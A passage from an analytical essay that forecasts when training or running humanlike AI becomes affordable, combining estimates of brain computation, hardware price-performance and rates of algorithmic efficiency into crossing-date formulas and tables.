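Unlike in the constant-rate formula, the exponent here itself grows exponentially, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Its yearly growth factor is 1.84× in 2005 and 2.14× by 2023. If growth had continued at 1.49× per year from the curve's 2005 value, $1,000 would have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2036 (own calculations). The assumption that progress would keep speeding up therefore moves the forecast 13 years earlier. The book's main text seems more cautious than its appendix. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the main text's argument as implying that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the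 appendix's curve passes 10¹⁸ before 2030.

AI Impacts made its own forecast in 2017, using ranges for the inputs. It put the brain's computation at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, based on how fast information moves within the brain. Dividing by $2.6 million, the price at which hardware would compete with a person earning $100 an hour, gave a threshold of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Cheap hardware at the time provided 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP per second per dollar, and the growth factor was between 1.16× and 1.78× per year. The formula put the crossing anywhere from 14 years before the forecast to 41 years after it.

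Both ends of that range use the slow rate of 1.16×, because slower progress puts the crossing further from the present, whether it is in the past or the future. At 1.78×, the same inputs give a range of only −3.5 to 10.5 years (own calculation). AI Impacts then replaced the end points with probability distributions and estimated a 30% chance that the crossing had already happened, a 45% chance that it would come by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

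### How much computation the brain does

The most thorough attempt to pin down the threshold is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy after discussions with more than 30 experts. He compared four approaches:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does
- scaling up from a part of the brain whose job existing programs can already do, as Moravec did with the retina
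- using the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information to set an upper limit
- inferring computation from the rate at which the brain moves information around, which he discussed only briefly.

Carlsmith relied most on the modelling approach, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He gave Moravec's approach less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

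These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and the true minimum could be lower. Carlsmith stressed that the science is far from settled.

In late 2025, $1,000 of chips provided about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit FLOP per second, based on Epoch AI's average. The table shows how long $1,000 of chips would then take to reach each estimate (own calculations).

| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | Years from late 2025 at 1.49× | Years from late 2025 at 1.3× |
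|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range) | already passed | already passed |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | under 1 | under 1 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith: more likely than not enough) | 6 | 9 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 12 | 18 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's plausible range) | 18 | 27 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more) | 41 | 62 |

Choosing between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ matters far more than choosing between the two rates, the reverse of the $100,000 training run.

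### Which hardware dates came true

Moravec's forecast has held up well. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, $1,000 of AI chips reached his threshold in about 2026. A complete computer costs more than its chips, but doubling the price would delay the date by only 1.7 years if performance per dollar grows 1.49× per year, which is still before 2030.

Counting operations this way ignores Moravec's distinction between general-purpose and specialised computers. He rated IBM's chess machine Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that only multiply matrices, so by that standard their rating should be lower too. The distinction makes little difference for running neural networks, which consist mostly of such multiplications.

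Kurzweil's forecast for $1,000 machines did not come true on time. In early 2023 the average $1,000 of AI chips provided about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, nearly 300 times less than he had forecast. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by about 2010, and Titan's peak in 2012 was 2.7 × 10¹⁶. By late 2025, chips provided about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, well inside AI Impacts' threshold range. If that figure grew by a factor of 1.49 per year, it would pass the top of the range about a year later (own calculations).

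So by 2012 at least one computer had exceeded both men's estimates of the brain's computing power. That year's landmark AI result was AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs.

### Why enough hardware was not enough

The brain estimates cover the speed needed to run a humanlike mind but not the computation needed to create one. Carlsmith's example is the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A $1,000 machine that exactly met Moravec's threshold would need about 32,000 years to perform the 10²⁶ FLOP of the training run priced above (own calculation).

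Memory is another obstacle. Moravec's threshold for it was 100 million megabytes, his estimate of the equivalent of what the brain stores. This works out to one megabyte for each MIPS, and he observed that computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history. AI chips have not kept to it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so reaching the threshold would take 1,250 of them, at a cost of over $30 million (own calculation). Speed has reached his target at about the price he expected, but enough fast memory still costs tens of thousands of times more than that.

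A crossing date estimates when someone could afford the computation, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will buy it for AI research. Moravec points out that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank and more groups shared it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers exceeded 10¹³ operations per second, his threshold from the 1980s, but none was available for robotics.

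This leaves open how much the software depends on the hardware, which was the main disagreement among AI researchers of Moravec's generation. His adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought this was badly wrong. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and accumulated knowledge. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", meaning that software would follow once researchers had fast enough machines.

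Hanson reasoned that if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a laboratory could speed it up by dismissing most of its staff and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. This sounded absurd in 1998, but the computation now spent on a single leading model is far more than any research group could have used then.

MIT FutureTech mostly takes Moravec's side. Claude Shannon showed how to predict English text statistically in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1957. Hardware that could exploit these ideas arrived only decades later. The group also argues that faster computers would have led to the missing algorithms sooner, by showing researchers which approaches worked. That is plausible but hard to confirm from history, because hardware, budgets and algorithms all improved together. Moravec expected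 machines to become far more capable in the decade when the hardware got cheap, and they have, but much higher spending or much better methods could also explain their success.

The forum post *On AI and Compute* (2019) expresses the alternative as the equation capability = compute × algorithms. Its author expected that within about five years, projects would match the computation a human brain performs in 18 years, after which the field would be "left waiting on algorithmic advances". The post also estimated that the game-playing program AlphaZero already had about as much computing power as a blackbird. A commenter replied that the blackbird was vastly more impressive, since it copes with the real world and doesn't need millions of practice games to learn. If the equation is roughly right, the difference must come from the algorithms, which a hardware-only model holds fixed.

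## How fast algorithms reduce the computation needed

The hardware-only dates above assume that matching the capability of a 10²⁶ FLOP run will still take 10²⁶ FLOP in 2043. That is very unlikely, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. The forecast therefore needs a second rate, *a*, the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year. It is much harder to estimate than *h*. Estimates of *h* mostly lie between 1.2× and 1.6× per year, while the error bars for *a* in a review that Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI's newsletter run from about 1.1× to 300× per year.

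### Holding the capability fixed

The measurement starts with a capability, such as a particular score on a test. The researcher then looks up how much training computation developers needed to reach that score at different dates. If they needed *F*₁ FLOP in year *t*₁ and *F*₂ FLOP in year *t*₂,

*a* = (*F*₁ ÷ *F*₂)^(1 ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)).

Many papers give a halving time instead of the annual factor *a*. If the computation needed halves every *H* months, *a* is 2^(12 ÷ *H*), so a halving time of 16 months means a 1.7× reduction per year and one of 8 months means 2.8×.

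The researcher needs a release date, a capability score and a training computation figure for every model in the dataset. Developers often keep the training computation secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Capability scores are also a problem, because a test that separates this year's models well may be so easy for models released two years later that they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI's review attributes most of the uncertainty about *a* to this shortage of good data.

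There are two common ways to get a rate from the data. The simpler one, called "lines on a graph" in the review, looks at one capability level at a time. The researcher takes the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model had needed, and plots their computation on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line gives *a*. This method assumes very little about how AI works, but each line may be based on only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot.

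The alternative is to write an equation that links capability, computation and time, fit it to all the AI models at once, and solve it for the computation that a given capability would need at each date. This method uses far more of the data, but if the equation is wrong, the answer can be wrong too, even when the equation fits the data well.

### Measurements up to 2024

In the best-known early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI found that training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. That is a reduction of about 1.7× per year (own calculation).

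Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied image classifiers, but with a statistical model. They estimated that the computation needed halves every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), which is a 2.5× reduction per year (1.4× to 8×). Fitting lines gave much less stable halving times, from 7.7 months down to 0.67 months depending on the accuracy they held fixed. These equal reductions of 2.9× and about 250,000× per year (own conversions). No field makes steady progress at 250,000× per year. A line can get that steep if the first model to reach an accuracy level uses a lot of computation and another that needs far less follows within weeks.

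For language models, the usual reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 (own conversions), which people generally quote as 3×. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and much of what recent models can do comes from that stage.

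### The rate among leading models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale, so that models can still be compared when individual tests become too easy. It gives each of 179 models a capability number and each of 38 tests a difficulty number. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, higher on easier tests and lower on harder ones. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both.

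Next they related a model's capability, *C*, to its training computation, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with computation, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year and *C* stays fixed. Then *k* × ln *F* has to fall by Δ*b*, so ln *F* falls by Δ*b* ÷ *k*, and

*a* = *e*^(Δ*b* ÷ *k*).

The researchers estimated *k* from families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

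A modest change in *k* has a large effect on *a* because *k* is the divisor in an exponent. The Llama 2 family has a *k* of 0.20, which gives about 4× per year, while Llama 3.1 has a *k* of 0.12, which gives about 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they followed the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable models, they got 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

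By the same numbers, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with computation held constant. This suggests that a little over half of the improvement came from algorithms and data, and the rest from larger training runs.

### The rate for those who follow

The 6× estimate is a frontier rate. MIRI's post estimates the catch-up rate from models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's figures for their training computation and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a dozen score levels, the post draws a line through the record holders.

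The median slope is 16× per year. An average weighted toward levels with better data is 57×, which the post rounds to 60×. Slopes for individual levels range from about 2× to 30,000×. The highest figure is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation or less. As the author acknowledges, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

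A commenter objected that inefficient reference models accounted for the whole result. Many people believe that Grok 3 and Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, used huge amounts of computation to make up for weak algorithms, so matching them with much less would be easy. The commenter wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and with the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. In reply, the author removed both models and got a weighted average of 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter then accepted that the two models did not explain the result.

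They still disagreed about what the result means. The commenter thought it too high as a measure of real catch-up progress, partly because developers have become more likely to train for the tests and more test questions have leaked into training data. Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. A newer model can therefore look efficient on a chart of training computation while costing more to run. In one of the post's own checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the training computation, but it was more expensive to use because its answers were much longer.

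The author and the commenter made similar forecasts of how much less computation it would take, a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's release in September 2025, to match that model's score. The author's central forecast was 20 times less, and the commenter's was about 13 times less. The author's overall estimate for catch-up progress is also 20 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times.

The score level of 20 is probably the most useful part of MIRI's data for forecasts of more than a year or two. GPT-4 was probably the first model to reach it, in March 2023, and a line fitted to eight record holders over the next 28 months shows the computation needed falling 8.6× per year. The slopes for lower levels are too steep because they also start from GPT-4, and the dataset lacks weaker models that reached those levels earlier with less computation. The data for higher levels mostly cover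 less than a year. Ho and colleagues also tried line fitting, in an appendix, and got a median of about 10× with a range of 2× to 400×. They thought the method unreliable, but according to the MIRI post, it draws on more models than their main method, which rests on 12 Llama models.

### Attempts to combine the estimates

The tenfold yearly fall mentioned earlier as Epoch AI's best guess is Ho's personal estimate, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It is meant to cover all training computation, including post-training. It is higher than most estimates that cover only pretraining, and Ho says it might change from day to day. The review also includes a simple comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. They used about the same training computation, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Working back from how MMLU scores rise with computation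 gives a lower estimate of 2× to 5× per year.

A more recent combined estimate is lower still, at 2.5× per year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets this figure by averaging four estimates on a logarithmic scale, where it equals 0.92 a year. The falling price of running models gets half the weight. The two halving times above, for image classifiers and language models, get a sixth each, as does one component of a third study. That study accounts for a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700× comes from scale-dependent innovations, meaning improvements that help more in larger training runs. Tadepalli uses only the remaining 2.6×, which does not depend on scale and comes to about 1.1× per year.

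Tadepalli needed this pooled rate to estimate how much research AI could do on a fixed stock of chips, so the efficiency of running models mattered most. The rate is less suitable for forecasting training costs. The three training estimates alone average about 1.9× per year (own calculation), but they mostly describe the years before 2024 and largely omit post-training. The pooled rate is better evidence about long-run progress than about the last two years.

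| Source | What it measures | Fall in computation per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers, statistical model | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pretraining | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable language models | 6× | 1–50× |
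| MIRI | Catch-up, overall view | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | All training, personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of training and running efficiency | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved by a factor of almost a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In its review, Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a large gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Most of the gain may have come from data. Developers used to train on largely unselected web text. Now they filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate large amounts with other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

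DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from while using 3% of the computation, a saving of more than thirtyfold. Even so, Ho doubts that data explains all of the progress, since progress is still very fast in some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Scale-dependent innovations are the other candidate explanation, and Ho thinks both matter.

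Where a reduction in computation comes from can affect the date if the threshold is a sum of money. The FLOP count for a distilled model leaves out the computation used to train its teacher, and no FLOP count includes experts' fees. The computation needed to train a model could fall to $100,000 while the data it needs costs far more. Access can also be a problem, because a rival's private data is harder to get than a published algorithm, which anyone can copy, and the owner of a strong model can restrict who learns from its outputs. MIRI's post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

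Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong in the dataset. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because they wanted the relation between capability and the computation used in the final training run. The MIRI post includes them because people reproducing an old capability will normally use whatever models already exist. Each choice suits the question being asked, but developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so researchers can't reliably separate distilled models from the rest.

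### Post-training, laboratories and tests

Post-training makes algorithmic progress harder to measure because it can raise capability while leaving pretraining performance almost unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An estimate based on loss would show almost no progress across those three models.

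Using test scores fixes this but can introduce the opposite error. MIRI's scores include the benefits of post-training, while its computation figures generally cover only pretraining. The author believes that the great majority of the models used less than a tenth as much computation for post-training as for pretraining, which would make the error small. Some models, such as Grok 4, used much more. If developers keep expanding post-training, a count that leaves it out will make newer models look more efficient than they are. According to Epoch AI's review, there is too little public data on post-training computation to work out a trend.

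Differences between laboratories are another source of error. The 2024 study of language models assumed, in effect, that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho, who led that study, now calls the assumption clearly false and takes seriously an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that it could bias the result in either direction. In one case, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Line fitting has a similar problem because a laboratory with poor methods can set the starting point, as the argument over Grok 3 shows.

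Training for particular tests also pushes estimates upward. A developer who prepares a small model for the questions in an index can match an older model's score without matching its usefulness. Ho thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. It is a bigger worry for catch-up estimates than for the older ones, which were based on how well models classified pictures or predicted text. The catch-up estimate depends on an index that includes recent tests nobody was training for two years earlier.

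### The case for much slower progress

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that lasting improvements in learning algorithms have been far smaller than any of the popular figures. He gives full credit to the Transformer, the network design that language models have used since about 2018, but he thinks the field has since found less than a tenfold improvement over a well-configured Transformer, or roughly 30% a year.

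He reaches this estimate by going through the known inventions. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, may reduce the computation needed by 2× or 3×. Five smaller changes that other researchers tested gave less than 1.5× in total. He allows another 2× for tricks they didn't test. Multiplied together, these give 9× at most. Methods that let models handle longer texts were probably important too, but he has no figure for them.

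The "optimizations" that Byrnes counts separately can speed up a careless first version by perhaps 20×, but he argues that such gains are limited. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Laboratories have to redo this work whenever they buy new chips, so the work continues, but the gains don't keep accumulating.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× per year. Over seven years, that would be a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects that Amodei's estimate involves double counting. Suppose a laboratory keeps its chips 60% busy, buys many more, finds that they are only 40% busy because of delays in the connections between them, and then gets back to 60% through better programming. That is a 1.5× gain, but anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% use has already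 included it.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It costs about $73 to train and performs roughly as well as GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips and 8× from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total and did not measure them. If hardware contributed only 6×, everything else contributed about 100× over seven years, or 1.9× per year. Learning algorithms and data alone would account for 40×, or 1.7× per year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet (own calculations).

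Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and readers who knew something about it pushed back. One pointed out that DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts contained refinements he had not counted. Their comments persuaded him to raise his figure from between 3× and 5× to the current 10×. Others suggested that Amodei might have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years. Byrnes doesn't accept this defense of the claim, because he thinks Amodei must still believe in a total of at least 3,000× over the seven years.

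His 30% a year also leaves out data. He agrees that better data almost certainly reduces the computation needed, at least for companies that own it, but says he can't put a number on it. Since *a* includes data here, his argument doesn't show that *a* is as low as 1.3×. The nanochat comparison doesn't rule out faster rates either, because GPT-2 was small by present standards, so scale-dependent innovations would have helped it less than they help a modern run. I think his argument shows only that a tenfold rate seen over two years is weak evidence for a tenfold rate over seven.

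### Anthropic's disclosure

All these estimates come from people who mostly lack the leading laboratories' own figures. Anthropic released some of its figures in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available.

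His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says McCandlish also confirmed that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes post-training. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" still allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 reduced the computation needed about threefold.

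Kaplan's statement gives an upper limit on computation, which isn't enough to calculate a yearly rate. That calculation requires knowing how much computation was used to train two equally capable models at different dates. The statement does suggest that algorithms contributed more at Anthropic than the "little over half" implied by the 2025 estimates for the whole field.

The disclosure also affects outsiders' estimates of algorithmic progress, and whether it raises or lowers them depends on which models' computation they misjudged. If they have overestimated the computation in recent leading models but not in older ones, progress at the frontier has been faster than they think. If they have overestimated it in the model that first reached a given level of performance, the later fall in computation looks larger than it was, and catch-up progress has been slower than they think. An error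 of the same proportion in every year would not change the estimated rate.

The forecast starts from MIT FutureTech's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for a model like Claude Opus, which is probably too high for many of the 2026 models. If the true figure were half as large, the hardware-only date for training such a model for $100,000 would come 1.7 years earlier, assuming computation per dollar grows 1.49× per year (own calculation).

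### Which rate to use

The frontier rate applies to the first developer to reach a new capability, who cannot distil a model that doesn't exist yet and has no proof that the approach will work. For the next few years, 3× to 6× per year seems a reasonable range, with the lower end based on a decade of pretraining data and the upper end on the best recent models. The true rate could easily be outside this range. Calculating it requires knowing how much computation the old methods would have needed to reach today's capability. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate it by training smaller models with the old methods and extrapolating.

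The catch-up rate applies to the $100,000 example because followers can learn from the first model's outputs, read about its methods and avoid its failed experiments. About 10× per year is a sensible central value for the first two or three years. It is close to the slope for GPT-4's level and to the Epoch AI review's best guess, though lower than the MIRI author's 20×. This value assumes that followers can get good data and learn from strong models. A group without either would probably progress at closer to the frontier rate.

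Neither rate is safe to extend for long. At 20× per year, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in five years, and a single H100 could finish it in less than a day. At 10×, the same chip would need about a month. At 3×, the run would need about 400 H100s for a month (own calculations, at 40% utilisation). Researchers have followed AlexNet's and GPT-2's capabilities for seven years, and the computation needed to match them fell by a factor of 100 or less, whereas 10× per year would have reduced it by a factor of ten million. One chip may still be enough by 2031, but 2× to 3× per year has much better support for the later years of a long forecast.

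## Adding algorithmic efficiency to the calculation

In the hardware-only formula, a dollar buys more FLOP each year but the training run stays the same size. To include algorithmic progress, suppose that the run needs *F*₀ FLOP today and a dollar buys *P*₀. After *t* years, better algorithms have cut the run to *F*₀ × *a*^(−*t*) FLOP and a dollar buys *P*₀ × *h*^*t*, so the cost is

*C*(*t*) = (*F*₀ × *a*^(−*t*)) ÷ (*P*₀ × *h*^*t*) = *C*₀ × (*h* × *a*)^(−*t*).

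The cost falls by a factor of *h* × *a* each year. Setting it equal to the threshold and taking logarithms, as before, gives

*T* = *G* ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a*).

The yearly factors for hardware and algorithms multiply, so their logarithms add. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI also multiply the two gains. They compare the 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet with the 11-fold fall in the cost of computation that Moore's law would give over the same seven years. Together these make training 484 times cheaper, which would have taken about 18 years with better chips alone (own calculation). The 11-fold figure assumes that the cost of a FLOP halves every two years and does not come from measured prices.

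Counting halvings still works as a quick check if the two rates are added. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) measures efficiency gains in doublings per year. In that unit, chips improving 1.49× a year contribute 0.58 and algorithms improving 3× a year contribute 1.58, for a total of 2.16. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so the threshold is crossed in a little over four and a half years.

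Lu splits efficiency into four factors (chips, number formats, model design, and the software that keeps the chips busy) and warns that they interact strongly. The formula above ignores these interactions and treats *h* and *a* as constant and independent.

### The same fraction for every gap

Dividing the combined crossing time by the hardware-only one makes *G* cancel:

*T*(combined) ÷ *T*(hardware only) = ln *h* ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a*).

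With *h* at 1.49 and *a* at 3, the fraction is 0.27, so algorithmic progress shortens the wait by almost three quarters, however far away the threshold is.

The number of years that algorithmic progress takes off the forecast depends on how far the cost has to fall. For a tenfold fall, the wait drops from 5.8 years to 1.5, or by about four years. For a millionfold fall, it drops from 35 years to 9, or by about 25 (own calculations). An estimate that better algorithms bring an event forward by ten years therefore depends as much on the required fall in cost as on the pace of research.

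### The $100,000 run again

In the hardware-only forecast, the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run falls from $105 million in May 2026 to $100,000 in late 2043. The table adds algorithmic progress at four annual rates and keeps *h* at 1.49 (own calculations). The 2.23× rate is the annual equivalent of the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, 3× is the usual figure for language-model pretraining, 6× is the frontier rate from Ho and colleagues, and 10× is the central catch-up rate.

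| Algorithmic efficiency (*a*) | Yearly fall in cost | Wait | Date | Share of the hardware-only wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 1.49× | 17.4 years | late 2043 | 100% |
| 2.23× | 3.3× | 5.8 years | early 2032 | 33% |
| 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 years | start of 2031 | 27% |
| 6× | 8.9× | 3.2 years | mid-2029 | 18% |
| 10× | 14.9× | 2.6 years | end of 2028 | 15% |

The first modest gain moves the date most. Going from no progress to 2.23× brings it forward by almost twelve years, while going from 2.23× to 10× brings it forward by only three more. This is because the wait is inversely proportional to ln *h* + ln *a*. When only chips improve, the sum is small, so almost any addition is large by comparison. Even the 30% a year that Steven Byrnes allows for learning algorithms, not counting data, would bring the date forward by about seven years, to late 2036. Choosing between the disputed rates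 of 6× and 10× moves the date by about seven months.

Hardware assumptions matter much less once algorithmic progress is included. Switching *h* from 1.49 to 1.3 delayed the hardware-only date by nine years, but at *a* = 3 it delays the combined date by less than six months. Errors in the starting cost also have less effect. Using the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per chip-hour delays the crossing by about five months instead of a year and a half. If the model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Kaplan's disclosure makes plausible for some Claude models, the crossing comes about six months sooner instead of 1.7 years (own calculations).

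At *a* = 3, on the day the run crosses the threshold, it needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 165 times fewer than today, and a dollar buys 6.4 times as many FLOP as it does today. Most of the fall in cost therefore comes from algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders measure badly.

CNAS, an American think tank, estimates that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or 4× per year. At that rate, the $100,000 date would be around the middle of 2031. An *h* of 1.3 and an *a* of 3 also multiply to about 4, so the estimate may well rest on the same research and isn't much of an independent check.

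The 10× row seems the best guide for a group with good data and strong models to learn from, and the 3× row for anyone else. In both rows, the price covers only the final training run, so a newcomer with exactly $100,000 could not afford a failed attempt. Hernandez and Brown make the same reservation about their own figures, and add that searching for a better model design widens the gap between the cost of the final run and the cost of the whole project.

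### When the budget grows as well

So far the budget has stood still while the cost came down to meet it. Suppose instead that a company can spend *B*₀ on a training run today and raises that sum by a factor *s* each year. It can afford the run once its budget equals the cost:

*B*₀ × *s*^*T* = *C*₀ × (*h* × *a*)^(−*T*).

Moving all the yearly factors to one side and taking logarithms gives

*T* = *G* ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a* + ln *s*),

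where the gap is now between today's cost and today's budget. A company that starts with $100,000 and raises its budget by half each year would reach the $105 million run in 3.7 years at *a* = 3, by which time it would be spending about $440,000. Without better algorithms it would need 8.6 years. With a fixed budget, *s* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, which gives the earlier formula back.

The leading developers raise their budgets much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier language models grows 3.5× per year and the computation used to train them 5× per year. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the 1.49× improvement in chips is 5.2.

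These developers already have the $105 million, so the forecast for them needs a different event. Suppose a result would need 1,050 times the computation of a developer's largest run so far if the developer kept using today's methods. This gap is the same size as in the $100,000 example, but growth in physical computation alone closes it in 4.3 years. With *a* at 3, the developer reaches the result in 2.6 years.

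With the 5× figure, ln 5 replaces ln *h* + ln *s*, because the growth in computation already includes the effect of cheaper chips. Adding ln *h* would count that effect twice.

| What improves besides algorithms | Yearly growth in computation | Wait without algorithmic progress | Wait with *a* = 3 | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.49× | 17.4 years | 4.6 years | 12.8 |
| Chips, and a budget growing 1.5× | 2.2× | 8.6 years | 3.7 years | 5.0 |
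| Chips, and budgets growing as at the frontier | 5× | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 |

(Own calculations; the savings come from unrounded figures.)

The rate of algorithmic progress is the same in every row, but it shortens the wait by almost thirteen years in one case and less than two in another. It makes less difference when budgets grow rapidly, because budget growth then closes most of the gap and the wait is already short.

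The number of years attributed to algorithmic progress also depends on the order in which a forecaster adds the factors. If algorithms are added first to a forecast based on chips alone, they shorten it by 12.8 years, and spending then shortens it by another 2.1. If spending is added first, it accounts for 13.1 years and algorithms for only 1.8. Both orders give a final forecast of 2.6 years, so neither split is more correct. A claim that algorithmic progress brings AI forward by some number of years therefore means little unless the forecaster states which other factors were already included.

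The choice of baseline should depend on the event being forecast. The chips-only row suits a threshold that fixes the budget, such as "trainable for $100,000". The 5× row suits forecasts of what the richest developers will do next, for as long as they keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI expects budgets to keep rising through 2030, while Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can increase spending exponentially for long. If those developers' spending levelled off, the chips-only row would apply to them too, and the date would depend almost entirely on algorithmic progress.

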